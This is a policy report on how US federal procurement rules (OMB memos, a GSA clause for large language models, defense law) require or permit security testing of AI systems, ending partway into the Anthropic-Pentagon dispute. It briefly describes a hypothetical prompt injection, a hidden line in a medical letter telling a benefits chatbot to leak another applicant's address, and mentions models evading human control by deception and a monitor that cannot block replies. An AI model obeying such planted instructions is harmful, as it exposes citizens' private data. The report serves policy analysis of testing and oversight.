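# Federal procurement standards and evaluation ecosystems in US AI security policy

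## Federal purchasing rules and AI testing: the basics

Federal procurement is the process by which US government agencies buy goods and services from private firms. The government is the largest buyer in the world, and executive branch agencies, led by the Defense Department, make most of its purchases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* (2025). Agencies now buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as chatbots, coding assistants, and programs that sort documents or match faces. Every purchase is made under a contract, which can require security testing both before the agency starts using the AI and while it is in use.

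AI security means protecting AI systems, their data and their weights (the numbers, set in training, that make up a model) from attack. It also means protecting people from harm done with or by AI. A purchasing condition can serve either purpose, but the reasons for imposing it differ.

### From statute to contract

A testing condition reaches the vendor at the end of a long chain of decisions, and the early ones normally bind only the government.

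| Step | Who decides | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president | Agencies; vendors only where the text gives them a duty |
| Executive order | The president | Agencies |
| Memorandum | The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Agencies |
| Acquisition regulation | The FAR Council for all agencies; the Defense Department and the General Services Administration (GSA) for their own supplements | Contracting officers; vendors mainly through clauses |
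| Clause | The same rule-writers, or an agency that departs from the rules with permission | The vendor, once it stands in a signed contract |
| Solicitation | The agency's contracting officer | Bidders, as a condition of competing |
| Award | The contracting officer and the vendor | Both |
| Authorization to operate | A senior official of the agency | The agency; the vendor only as far as the contract provides |

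In the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, Congress told OMB, the president's budget and management office, to find a way to keep AI contracts in line with federal guidance on AI. It left most of the content to OMB. President Biden then set a deadline in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and OMB responded with memorandum M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024). All of these were instructions to officials. The memo imposed no duty directly on companies, so a company selling a chatbot could not breach it.

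The duty arises from a clause, a standard term that a contracting officer puts into the contract. Most clauses come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for executive agencies. The FAR Council writes it, and the bodies now taking comments on the council's rules are the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, GSA, NASA and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department (Edwards 2026, *FAR Council Issues 4 Proposed Rules Under Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Initiative*). The Defense Department adds its own supplement, the DFARS, and GSA, which buys on behalf of many agencies, adds the GSAR. Some clauses are mandatory and others optional (Manuel, Halchin and colleagues 2015, *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)*). The difference can matter in court because judges may treat a contract that omits a mandatory FAR clause as if it contained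 the clause, under a rule that lawyers call the Christian doctrine. That doctrine does not obviously cover a term that an agency drafts for itself based on an OMB memo.

The FAR Council is rewriting the entire FAR. It began in 2025 by posting model "class deviations", texts that let an agency depart from the existing regulation before formal rulemaking. Virtually all agencies adopted them, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) by the law firm Wiley. The Council then issued eight of twelve planned proposed rules, in two rounds on June 23 and September 18, 2026. Wiley expected the remaining four before the end of the year (*FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, 2026). The proposals give no date for final rules.

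The FAR Council wants the rewrite to remove whatever is neither required by statute nor essential to sound procurement, so a new AI testing clause that no statute requires would run against the rewrite's stated purpose. Under the proposed rules for commercial products, an agency would also generally need a deviation to add any clause that the FAR does not prescribe for such purchases, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *RFO Round Two* (2026). Most chatbots are commercial products, so an agency that wanted its own testing clause would have to obtain a deviation or wait for the FAR Council to prescribe one.

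Vendors first see the terms in the solicitation, the agency's published request for offers, while they can still walk away. If the solicitation omits a right to test, the agency has to negotiate for it after award, with a vendor that set its price on the assumption that no such right existed. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *1.602-1 Authority* allows only a contracting officer to commit the government, and only within the limits of a written delegation. A program manager's informal agreement with a vendor that testing can wait is therefore not binding. The contracting officer must also check that the contract meets every requirement of law, executive order and regulation.

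Federal information security law makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's systems. After a contract is awarded, an AI system that runs as an information system for an agency still needs an authorization to operate before deployment under OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the memo now in force. The agency official who signs the authorization accepts the remaining risk. The official can refuse to sign, which gives the vendor a strong reason to cooperate, but can compel the vendor to produce only the evidence it promised in the contract.

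Both OMB memos exclude the intelligence agencies, AI that forms part of a national security system, and common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. They also exclude AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work. Their rules on buying AI therefore do not apply when a consultant uses an untested chatbot to help draft a report for an agency, although the agency may ask for disclosure.

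### The vocabulary of testing

An agency that pays disability benefits might want a chatbot for its caseworkers. It would run on a large language model, a program trained on a lot of text to generate text in reply. The chatbot would read citizens' files, including medical letters, bank details and home addresses.

An evaluation measures what the system does, using a planned and stated method. The agency could ask the chatbot the same question about each of a thousand closed cases and count the answers that match what its caseworkers had established. Someone else could then repeat the procedure and compare the counts. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make the system fail. For example, a tester might hide a line in an applicant's medical letter that instructs the chatbot to print another applicant's address. A successful attack shows the agency that the system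 has a weakness, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that the system is secure, because a more skilled tester, or the same tester with more time, might have succeeded.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, reported no agreement on the scope, structure or criteria of red-teaming in AI. They traced the practice to Kriegsspiel, a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812 with red pieces for the enemy, and then to the teams that tested classified computer systems for the National Security Agency in the 1980s. They objected that current AI red-teaming mostly probes the model and neglects the system around it. At the benefits agency, testers of the model alone would try prompts on the bare language model, while testers of the whole system would also target the file store, the login page and the caseworker who pastes an answer into a letter without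 reading it.

In its 2023 order, the White House defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, most often by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed that this definition went beyond security and did not strictly require an attack. The definition is loose enough that a vendor could accurately call an ordinary quality check red-teaming.

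An agency has to decide whose account of the test results to trust. The cheapest option is an attestation, a signed statement from the vendor that it meets a requirement, such as keeping applicants' files out of its training data. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes third-party auditing as an independent examination of a company's finances, operations or compliance against established standards. For the chatbot, an auditor would check the access logs and training records to see whether applicants' files had been kept out of the training data.

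Certification is formal recognition, often after an audit, that a company or product meets a set benchmark. Later buyers can rely on it without repeating the work. Accreditation applies to the auditing firm or laboratory, not the AI product. A higher body examines the assessor and recognizes it as competent and independent. An authorization to operate is a separate decision, and an official may refuse it even to a product that has every available certification.

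It also matters what the test is about. "Is the chatbot secure?" runs together three matters that call for different skills:

- **The security of the system and its data.** Can an intruder break into the file store, steal applicants' records from the vendor's servers or copy the model's weights?
- **Behavior under attack.** Can hostile input make the chatbot leak or mislead, as the hidden line in the medical letter might, although nobody has broken into anything?
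- **Dangerous capabilities of the underlying model.** Could the model help a person with bad intentions do serious harm somewhere else?

The 2023 order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" listed examples of dangerous capabilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its vendor had added safeguards against such uses.

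A benefits agency has a buyer's ordinary interest in the security of its files and in how its chatbot behaves under attack, because its own applicants suffer if either fails. A clause that requires tests of dangerous capabilities instead uses the purchase to protect third parties. The agency's chatbot may never receive a question about pathogens, and the agency could block such questions, but the vendor's other customers could still use the same model. Governments often buy with such purposes in mind, but a benefits agency has no virologists or people who write software exploits on staff, so it would need help to judge the results.

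### The argument for purchasing as a lever

Advocates of using procurement as a tool of AI policy cite authority, speed and reach. Moreira Tomei and colleagues group procurement with insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence as market mechanisms that can work alongside regulation. They do not claim that market forces alone would protect the public.

The point about authority is the most secure, because the government, like any buyer, can set terms for what it buys without any new power over private sales. This matters in 2026 because Washington has declined to create such a power. Alabama Public Radio's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that President Trump's June 2026 order relies on companies' voluntary cooperation and expressly disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. A purchasing condition is also voluntary,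 because a vendor can turn down the contract without breaking the law. It would lose the government as a customer, so the condition's influence depends on how much the vendor wants to sell to the government.

The argument from speed seems plausible, since an agency can change its contract terms without waiting for Congress to vote. The argument from reach assumes that a vendor who changes its product for one very large buyer will often sell the changed product to everyone, because two versions cost more to maintain than one. But the vendor might just as well build a separate government edition and leave the public version unchanged. Both arguments rest on predictions about how agencies and firms will behave, and neither should count as established until it has been checked against the record.

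### The rules of 2023 and 2024, and their replacement

The first federal attempt to write AI testing into purchasing began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. In it, he asked OMB to make recommendations to agencies on external testing of AI, including red-teaming of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), and on independent evaluation of vendors' claims about effectiveness and risk. OMB first issued general guidance on agencies' use of AI, memorandum M-24-10. It then built on that guidance in its purchasing memo, M-24-18, issued on September 24, 2024.

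M-24-18's most explicit provisions on red-teaming covered "general use enterprise-wide" generative AI, which agencies buy for broad use without knowing in advance every task it will do. Contracts for these tools had to require vendors to document their testing before and after deployment, the results of red-teaming, including any by third parties, and the steps they took to fix the problems found. The documents had to be detailed enough for the agency to understand the basis of the conclusions and, where practicable, reproduce the results. OMB encouraged agencies to have the documents cover nine categories of risk, which included dangerous capabilities, such as providing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, as well as data privacy and "confabulation", the confident invention of facts. The benefits agency's chatbot would probably not have been covered by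 this provision, because OMB exempted tools built for a narrow purpose. It would more likely have come under the memo's separate rules for AI that affects people's rights.

In the red-teaming provision, OMB asked for documentation but set no pass mark and named no particular test. Agencies could accept documentation from the US AI Safety Institute, then the Commerce Department's AI testing body, as part of the evidence, but they did not have to obtain it. For facial recognition, by contrast, OMB used the same memo to tell agencies to seek contract terms under which vendors would submit their systems, where practicable, to a named, existing evaluation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory.

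The requirements had little time to work. New contracts for AI affecting rights or safety had to comply by December 1, 2024. For everything else, the memo applied to solicitations issued on or after March 23, 2025, 180 days after its date and almost seventeen months after the executive order. By then President Trump had taken office and, on January 23, signed Executive Order 14179, which directed OMB to revise M-24-18 to fit a policy of American dominance in AI, according to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). OMB replaced M-24-18 with M-25-22 on April 3, eleven days after the general starting date. It replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 at the same time, according to PYMNTS's *White House Gives Federal Agencies Greater Flexibility in Adopting AI*.

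The episode gives little support to the argument that procurement rules can be put in place quickly. The earlier memo needed no act of Congress, yet it took well over a year to reach most contracts, and a new administration withdrew it less than three months after taking office. Its replacement had a 180-day delay, to September 30, 2025, so solicitations issued in the interval fell under neither memo.

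Officials justified the change as a way to speed up AI adoption. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement for the government's lag in using AI. M-25-22 still requires contracts to let agencies monitor and evaluate what they buy, but it has no equivalent to the earlier requirement that vendors document their red-teaming.

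## What federal contracts now require of AI vendors

The main civilian rules now in force give agencies the right to test AI systems and to receive documents from vendors, but they seldom oblige a vendor to run a particular test. An agency that has only the right to test must find the testers and the money, and may never test the system. Many contracts also impose a duty to document, which requires the vendor to describe whatever testing it chose to do. If a contract instead obliges the vendor to have the system tested, the vendor must produce results or risk losing the business.

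### OMB's three memos

OMB requires agencies to do the testing. Its April 2025 memo on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The benefits agency's chatbot would qualify if caseworkers relied mainly on its answers to grant or refuse a claim. The agency would then have to test it before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results, plan for the risks, assess its likely impact, monitor it in use and ensure a human can intervene.

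Agencies had one year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Noncompliance affects the vendor only indirectly, through the loss of a customer.

OMB expected that agencies would often lack access to a commercial product's code, model or data. An agency in that position may query the service and observe its responses, or give the vendor test cases and collect the results. The benefits agency could run its thousand closed cases either way, although the second method relies on the vendor to report its own failures. Neither method has to involve an attack, so an agency could satisfy the requirement with ordinary questions and never learn how the chatbot handles a hostile instruction hidden in a medical letter.

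M-25-22, the purchasing memo, supplies the matching contract right to monitor and evaluate.

OMB added documentation requirements for large language models (LLMs) in memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025. Agencies must obtain an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report problems, and a model, system or data card, which briefly describes how the developer built a system and how well it performs. They can ask for more, including the results of the vendor's own evaluations, but OMB advised them against demanding model weights. A vendor that had done little testing could still meet the card requirement with a card that contains little detail. OMB wrote the memo to enforce a presidential order against ideological bias in AI, so security was not its main purpose.

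### The GSA clause

GSA turned parts of this guidance into standard contract language. On September 28, 2026, it issued GSAR 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems*, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, with formal rulemaking to follow, although Mondaq's title calls it a final rule.

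GSA had to fit the clause into an overhaul meant to shorten the procurement rules. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, told GSA's contracting staff that a deviation may add new language where an executive order or OMB memorandum requires it. OMB memorandum M-25-22 met that condition by directing agencies to put certain terms in AI contracts. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) describes the first public draft of the clause as issued under that memo.

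Since October 19, GSA contracting officers have had to include the clause in new solicitations within its scope. Under Koses's rules, they may also add it to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning the vendor must get something of value in return. For the Federal Supply Schedules, GSA's catalog of pre-negotiated contracts, GSA plans to refresh the solicitations and modify existing contracts in bulk, according to MeriTalk. Other agencies will encounter the clause when they order through GSA's contracts, but it does not automatically apply to contracts they write under their own rules.

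#### Which purchases it covers

Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause applies if a purchase meets two conditions. The government must be buying an LLM, or a system in which LLM functions are a "material feature". Government data must also go directly into the model or come out of it. The benefits chatbot would meet both, because caseworkers would feed it applicants' files and read its answers.

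The clause normally excludes commercial products in which the LLM is incidental, as well as a contractor's internal tools that the government neither receives nor uses. But it expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A word processor with a minor AI feature might therefore be exempt, while one sold as a drafting assistant might be covered. Vendors keep adding AI features to office software, so contracting officers will have to make this distinction repeatedly.

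#### Who may test, and what follows

Under the clause, as quoted by FedScoop, the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments of the LLM", covering "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". The vendor must accept these assessments, but that sentence does not require it to run one or to pass one before the sale. Legal 500's table of the clause's deadlines lists notices of model changes, violations and incidents, but no deadline for testing.

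The list does not name security, but an agency could test the chatbot's resistance to hidden instructions under "safety" or the open-ended "other factors". The phrase "other factors" is broad enough to include dangerous capabilities too. The word "automated" is more restrictive. It fits a program that sends thousands of hostile prompts overnight and scores the replies better than it fits a human red team that spends two weeks looking for a way from the chatbot into the file store. An agency that wants human red-teaming would be wise to say so in its solicitation.

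The clause also overrides the contractor's commercial terms, as Mondaq notes, and industry disliked this in every version. The override could matter to testers because vendors' standard terms may forbid customers from trying to get around a product's safeguards, which is what a red team does. Where such a ban conflicts with the government's right to assess the model, the government's right should prevail.

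The vendor has one duty directly related to testing. On request, it must provide documentation and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" in the president's order, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). This duty concerns neutrality and accuracy, so a vendor could fully meet it without describing any attempt to break into its system.

The government may suspend use of the LLM at any time. FedScoop reports that if the government terminates the contract for cause, the vendor can also owe decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the affected order. The power to suspend probably matters more in practice, because an agency can use it immediately, without first proving a breach.

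#### What the vendor must report

A test result describes the model as it was on the day of the test, and vendors change their models often. The clause deals with this through notices:

| Event | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|
| A "Material Change", such as adding or replacing an LLM | Give written notice 30 calendar days in advance |
| A change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance or truthfulness | Notify within seven calendar days |
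| The model's provider announces that it will retire the model | Notify within five business days of the provider's announcement |
| A material violation of the clause | Notify within 72 hours of learning of it |
| A security incident that may affect government data | Report within 72 hours of discovery, then update daily until it is resolved |

With 30 days' notice, the benefits agency could rerun its closed cases and hidden-instruction attacks on the replacement model before caseworkers depended on it. The seven-day notice covers a loss of quality or safety, whatever caused it, and may arrive when the weaker version is already in use.

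The seven-day rule also comes close to requiring vendors to test, although GSA did not write it that way. A vendor can hardly report that an update has weakened its guardrails unless it measured them before and after. But a vendor that does no testing may have nothing to report, and the agency would struggle to show that the vendor had broken the rule. The government's own assessments could fill this gap if agencies repeat them after every change a vendor reports.

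The incident-reporting rule protects government data more than the model. It covers incidents that affect an LLM used for the contract and that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that data. A vendor would have to report intruders who copied applicants' files from its servers, but if they copied only the model's weights, it could argue that this clause required no report. Yet the thieves could then study the model behind the agency's chatbot and prepare attacks on it.

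MeriTalk reports that contractors must also supply commercially reasonable means for human oversight and tracing. If a system retrieves documents, reasons in intermediate steps or takes actions, users must be able to see a summary of the steps it records, and administrators must have an audit trail. For example, if the chatbot printed the wrong person's address, the trail might show that it opened a medical letter and then looked up a stranger's file. The summary covers only recorded steps, and vendors do not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

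#### The company behind the model

The firm that signs the contract, called the prime contractor, often did not build the model. One company may develop it, another host it and a third build the chatbot around it. The prime contractor is still responsible for compliance and must use best efforts to vet its subcontractors. It must also pass relevant terms down to those that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or operating the system. According to Legal 500, the contractor may show a subcontractor's fitness with attestations and existing audit or certification documents, including those from FedRAMP, the government's cloud security program.

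This arrangement follows an argument that the chipmaker Nvidia made over the summer. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, its external affairs chief, according to FedScoop. That approach is sensible for protecting files but less helpful to someone testing the model, because usually only the model's author knows how it was trained and what it did in early safety tests. If the prime contractor runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the author may never see government data and so may owe the agency nothing.

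GSA also treats open models differently according to how much their developers publish. Contractors need not extend rules on foreign control to a "fully open" model, whose developer publishes its architecture, weights, code and data. This exception does not cover an open-weight model, whose developer publishes only the weights. Publishing more material gives outside testers more to examine but does not prove that anyone has examined it.

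### What changed between the drafts

GSA circulated an early draft in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026), and published a fuller one on March 6. It first gave companies two weeks to comment, then extended the deadline to April 3. It published a second draft on June 17. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) says the agency might next issue a deviation, begin formal rulemaking, or do both. GSA held a public listening session in July and took written comments until August 3.

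| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Contracts for AI capabilities of any kind | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which the LLM is a material feature and government data goes directly in or comes out |
| Foreign AI | Ban on components that non-US entities make, develop or control | Preference for LLMs from US-incorporated firms | Preference for US systems; disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |
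| Subcontractors | Prime contractor answers for its AI providers | Four sets of terms for four roles in the supply chain | Terms pass to firms that handle government data |
| Suspension of use | For noncompliance | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, for incidents at any contractor handling government data | Within 72 hours, for incidents that affect the contract's LLM and may affect the data |

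The March text of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contracting officers to insert the clause in every contract "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted that GSA did not define that phrase, so the clause could have covered parcel-sorting software as well as chatbots. The final version applies to language models and covers far fewer systems. It excludes face-matching software, for example.

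GSA wrote the March draft soon after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup" with the AI developer Anthropic. That draft would have given the government a license to use a vendor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred vendors from refusing to produce outputs or perform certain analyses on the basis of their own discretionary policies, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). This was awkward for security because developers train models to refuse some requests so that they do not help people cause harm, and a tester would count those refusals as a safeguard. GSA narrowed the license in June, and the final text requires vendors to report weaker guardrails as a problem within a week.

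PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, approved of the June draft's narrower license and more risk-based approach to foreign ownership, but called the terms for developers of open-weight models unworkable and asked for a phased start. BSA, a software industry group, wanted the clause limited to LLM developers. It argued that firms that only provide services using someone else's commercial model would probably be unable to comply. GSA partly accommodated these objections by dropping the four sets of terms for different roles and tying the duties to the handling of data, but it kept the prime contractor responsible for a model that the contractor may not control.

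Most of these revisions reduced what vendors owe, but the change to suspension gave the government more latitude. The June text let the government stop using a model until the vendor had satisfactorily addressed performance problems, which implied that a suspension needed a reason and would eventually end. The final text includes neither limit. GSA kept this broad power, which needs almost no enforcement, but dropped detailed duties that it might have struggled to enforce.

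### The dispute over ideological testing

The phrase "unbiased AI principles" comes from an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Trump argued that developers who build ideological or social agendas into a model make its answers less accurate. He cited a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. He said the government should hesitate to regulate private AI products but should not buy ones that sacrifice truthfulness to ideology. He directed agencies to buy only LLMs that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

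Agencies have a reasonable interest in buying AI models that give accurate and neutral answers. An agency that asks for a historical summary wants a correct one, and a caseworker who asks for a letter about housing benefit does not want it to include a paragraph on housing policy. But neutrality is hard to define in a contract. GSA's June draft would have required contractors to ensure that a model was "truthful" and a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" free of "ideological dogmas". It would also have forbidden them to introduce partisan bias through training data, fine-tuning or system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. A single slanted answer among millions might have put a vendor in breach. A vendor that had licensed the model from another firm might not have known how the bias got there.

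The principles were among the main complaints from civil society groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and two other organizations raised them in a joint letter, and the software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule. GSA then cut most of the language on the principles. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first when users ask for facts or analysis, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A vendor breaches the reasonable-efforts duty by failing to try, so a bad answer from the model is not a breach by itself.

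Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah". She told Will that GSA could do only so much while the executive order remained in effect, and that the revisions reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was. A GSA spokesperson said the agency had been "highly collaborative" and had revised the clause to reduce duplicate compliance work and make it more practical for commercial vendors.

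The government still kept its right to assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supported testing for bias but said she did not know what the phrase meant. She feared officials could use it to reject vendors over output they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought the final text left less opportunity for political misuse than the drafts, but that an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

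McSherry's objection is stronger because it is partly technical. To measure unsolicited ideological content, a tester would need a fixed set of prompts and a rule for deciding which replies count, and two testers applying the rule should mostly agree. Some cases would be simple, such as a political slogan at the end of a tax form. But if a user asks why a coastal town floods more often than it used to, one tester may consider a mention of climate change part of the answer and another may consider it unsolicited.

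The softer duty also gives vendors limited protection, because an agency can suspend a product even if the vendor has met it. A vendor could make every reasonable effort and still have its product suspended on the day it is assessed, by a method the vendor has never seen. The vendor might have a claim for payment, depending on the rest of the contract. Publishing the assessment method would reduce the risk of such a suspension and help agencies defend those they ordered for good security reasons, which vendors might otherwise suspect were politically motivated.

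### Defense contracts

Congress has given the Defense Department more specific instructions on AI security than it has given civilian agencies. The relevant provisions are three sections of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025.

In section 1513, Congress told the department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for the AI it acquires. The framework must cover risks such as model theft, tampering, poisoned training data and insiders who abuse their access. The department must then amend its acquisition rules, or take similar action, so that companies developing, deploying, storing or hosting the AI follow those practices. Congress wanted the framework to build on existing ones, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the department's program for checking its contractors' security.

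Of the texts described here, this one comes closest to imposing an enforceable duty on vendors, because a company that fails a required certification can lose its eligibility for the contract. But the duty mainly concerns how well the company protects its systems. A developer could secure its model weights perfectly and still sell a chatbot that follows an instruction hidden in a letter, and certifying the company's defenses would not reveal that flaw.

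The other two sections apply to the department itself. Section 1512 calls for a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems, including protection against manipulated inputs and model theft. Section 1533 directs a team from several parts of the department to create, by June 1, 2027, a common framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. The department would do these assessments itself, much as OMB requires civilian agencies to test high-impact AI themselves.

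An internal team can query a commercial model as any customer can, but it will need a contract that entitles it to the vendor's earlier test results, a version of the model without its safeguards, or time with the vendor's engineers.

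## How much influence federal purchasing has over AI developers

A vendor will accept a testing clause only if it wants the government's business more than it dislikes the clause. Agencies spend too little directly with AI developers for that spending alone to give them much influence over how models are built. But developers also sell through federal contractors, and could lose those sales too in a dispute with the government. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested the limits of that pressure.

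### The money at stake

In July 2025, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The next month, Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced a deal to supply the company's government models to all three branches of the federal government. The deal was part of OneGov, the agency's program of government-wide agreements with software companies.

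The $200 million is a ceiling. If the department spent all of it, Anthropic would receive an average of $100 million a year. The company told the court that the government's measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they stood in full. Anthropic must therefore have expected at least $2 billion in revenue that year, so the defense agreement could have supplied no more than 5% of it. The true share was probably far lower, because Anthropic has many customers with no connection to defense.

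Anthropic feared a loss at least twenty times the yearly value of the agreement, so most of it had to come from other customers. It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients with ties to the department. Anthropic made these estimates for a lawsuit, in which it had good reason to stress the harm, but the government did not dispute that defense contractors had begun to reconsider their reliance on Claude. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

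### Why influence can exceed the government's share of sales

Federal purchasing influences AI developers mainly through contractors. A company that builds Claude into a product for the Pentagon has to meet the Pentagon's terms, and flowdown clauses require it to pass some of those terms on to its suppliers. The developer then gets the same demand from many customers, some of which may spend more with it than the agency does.

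Federal purchasing decisions can also affect a developer's reputation. Moreira Tomei and colleagues argue that businesses hesitate to adopt AI because they cannot measure its risks, and that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. A business that cannot measure the risks itself might treat a federal agency's approval as evidence that a product is safe and a federal ban as evidence that it is dangerous, whatever the reason for the ban.

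Developers also invest heavily in access to classified work. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, GSA and the Pentagon authorized Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work in government clouds. A developer that stops working with the government loses much of the value of these approvals. But it also has some bargaining power, because a competitor without them cannot quickly replace it.

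The last reason is the cost of maintaining two products. Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a replacement. If a federal buyer wants a change that requires new training, the developer may find it cheapest to make the change for everyone. Filters, activity logs and terms of use are much cheaper to vary for each customer. A purchasing condition is therefore more likely to change the product the public uses if it affects training than if it affects these controls.

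### Evidence from green buildings

The best quantitative evidence that public purchasing changes private markets comes from construction. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) studied California cities that required new public buildings to be green but did not apply the rule to private developers. It compared these cities with similar ones that had no such rule, tracking private use of LEED, a certification standard for green buildings.

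Private developers adopted LEED more often in cities with a purchasing rule, and more local building professionals acquired LEED expertise. Cities with environmentally minded residents might have seen more green building even without a rule, so a simple comparison would have exaggerated the effect. To account for this, Simcoe and Toffel matched similar cities and used instrumental variables, a statistical method that isolates policy differences unrelated to local demand.

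The result supports the argument that public purchasing can spread a standard beyond the government. It also suggests that this happens because a city that orders green buildings gives architects and contractors a reason to learn the standard, and private clients can then hire them. Federal demand for red-teaming could similarly give testers steady work and make them available to other buyers.

But the California cities could point to an existing green-building standard with an established certification process. AI security testing has no equally settled standard, so an agency would first have to decide what to ask for. A city can also be a major client for local builders, while the largest AI developers sell worldwide. And a green building can lower a private owner's energy bills, whereas a company that buys a chatbot gains little from a test showing that the model cannot help a stranger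 make a weapon. The California evidence is therefore more relevant to data security and resistance to attack, which private buyers also want, than to dangerous capabilities.

### Separate government versions and open-weight models

A vendor is likely to build a separate government version of its product if federal users need something the vendor would not give the public. Anthropic did this with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users that the Pentagon has used since March 2025. The public version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor that scores prompts for risk but cannot block replies, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

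An agency might want such a version because its staff, such as disease researchers, may have good reason to ask questions that a developer does not want its model to answer for everyone. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the CDC and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

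Selling the government a separate version of an AI product weakens the argument that federal conditions will protect the public. If the Pentagon pays for better defenses against hidden instructions, the vendor can put them in the government version alone. Test results for one version also may not apply to the other. A red team that finds the public chatbot hard to misuse has learned little about a government version with fewer safeguards, so agencies should ask which version a vendor's report describes.

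Federal purchasing puts little pressure on developers of open-weight models. A contractor can download a model and run it for an agency without signing anything with the developer, so the clauses in the agency's contract bind only the contractor. The developer also loses no revenue if the agency stops using the model, so a threat to buy elsewhere has little effect.

The agency can still place duties on the contractor that runs the model. Because the contractor has the weights, it can test the model more thoroughly than a customer who only sends prompts to a remote service. It cannot make the original developer disclose the training data or fix a weakness. It may be able to retrain its own copy, but this would leave the flaw in every other copy.

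### The Anthropic dispute

#### The contract terms

The Pentagon's terms of use for Claude were already looser than the public ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

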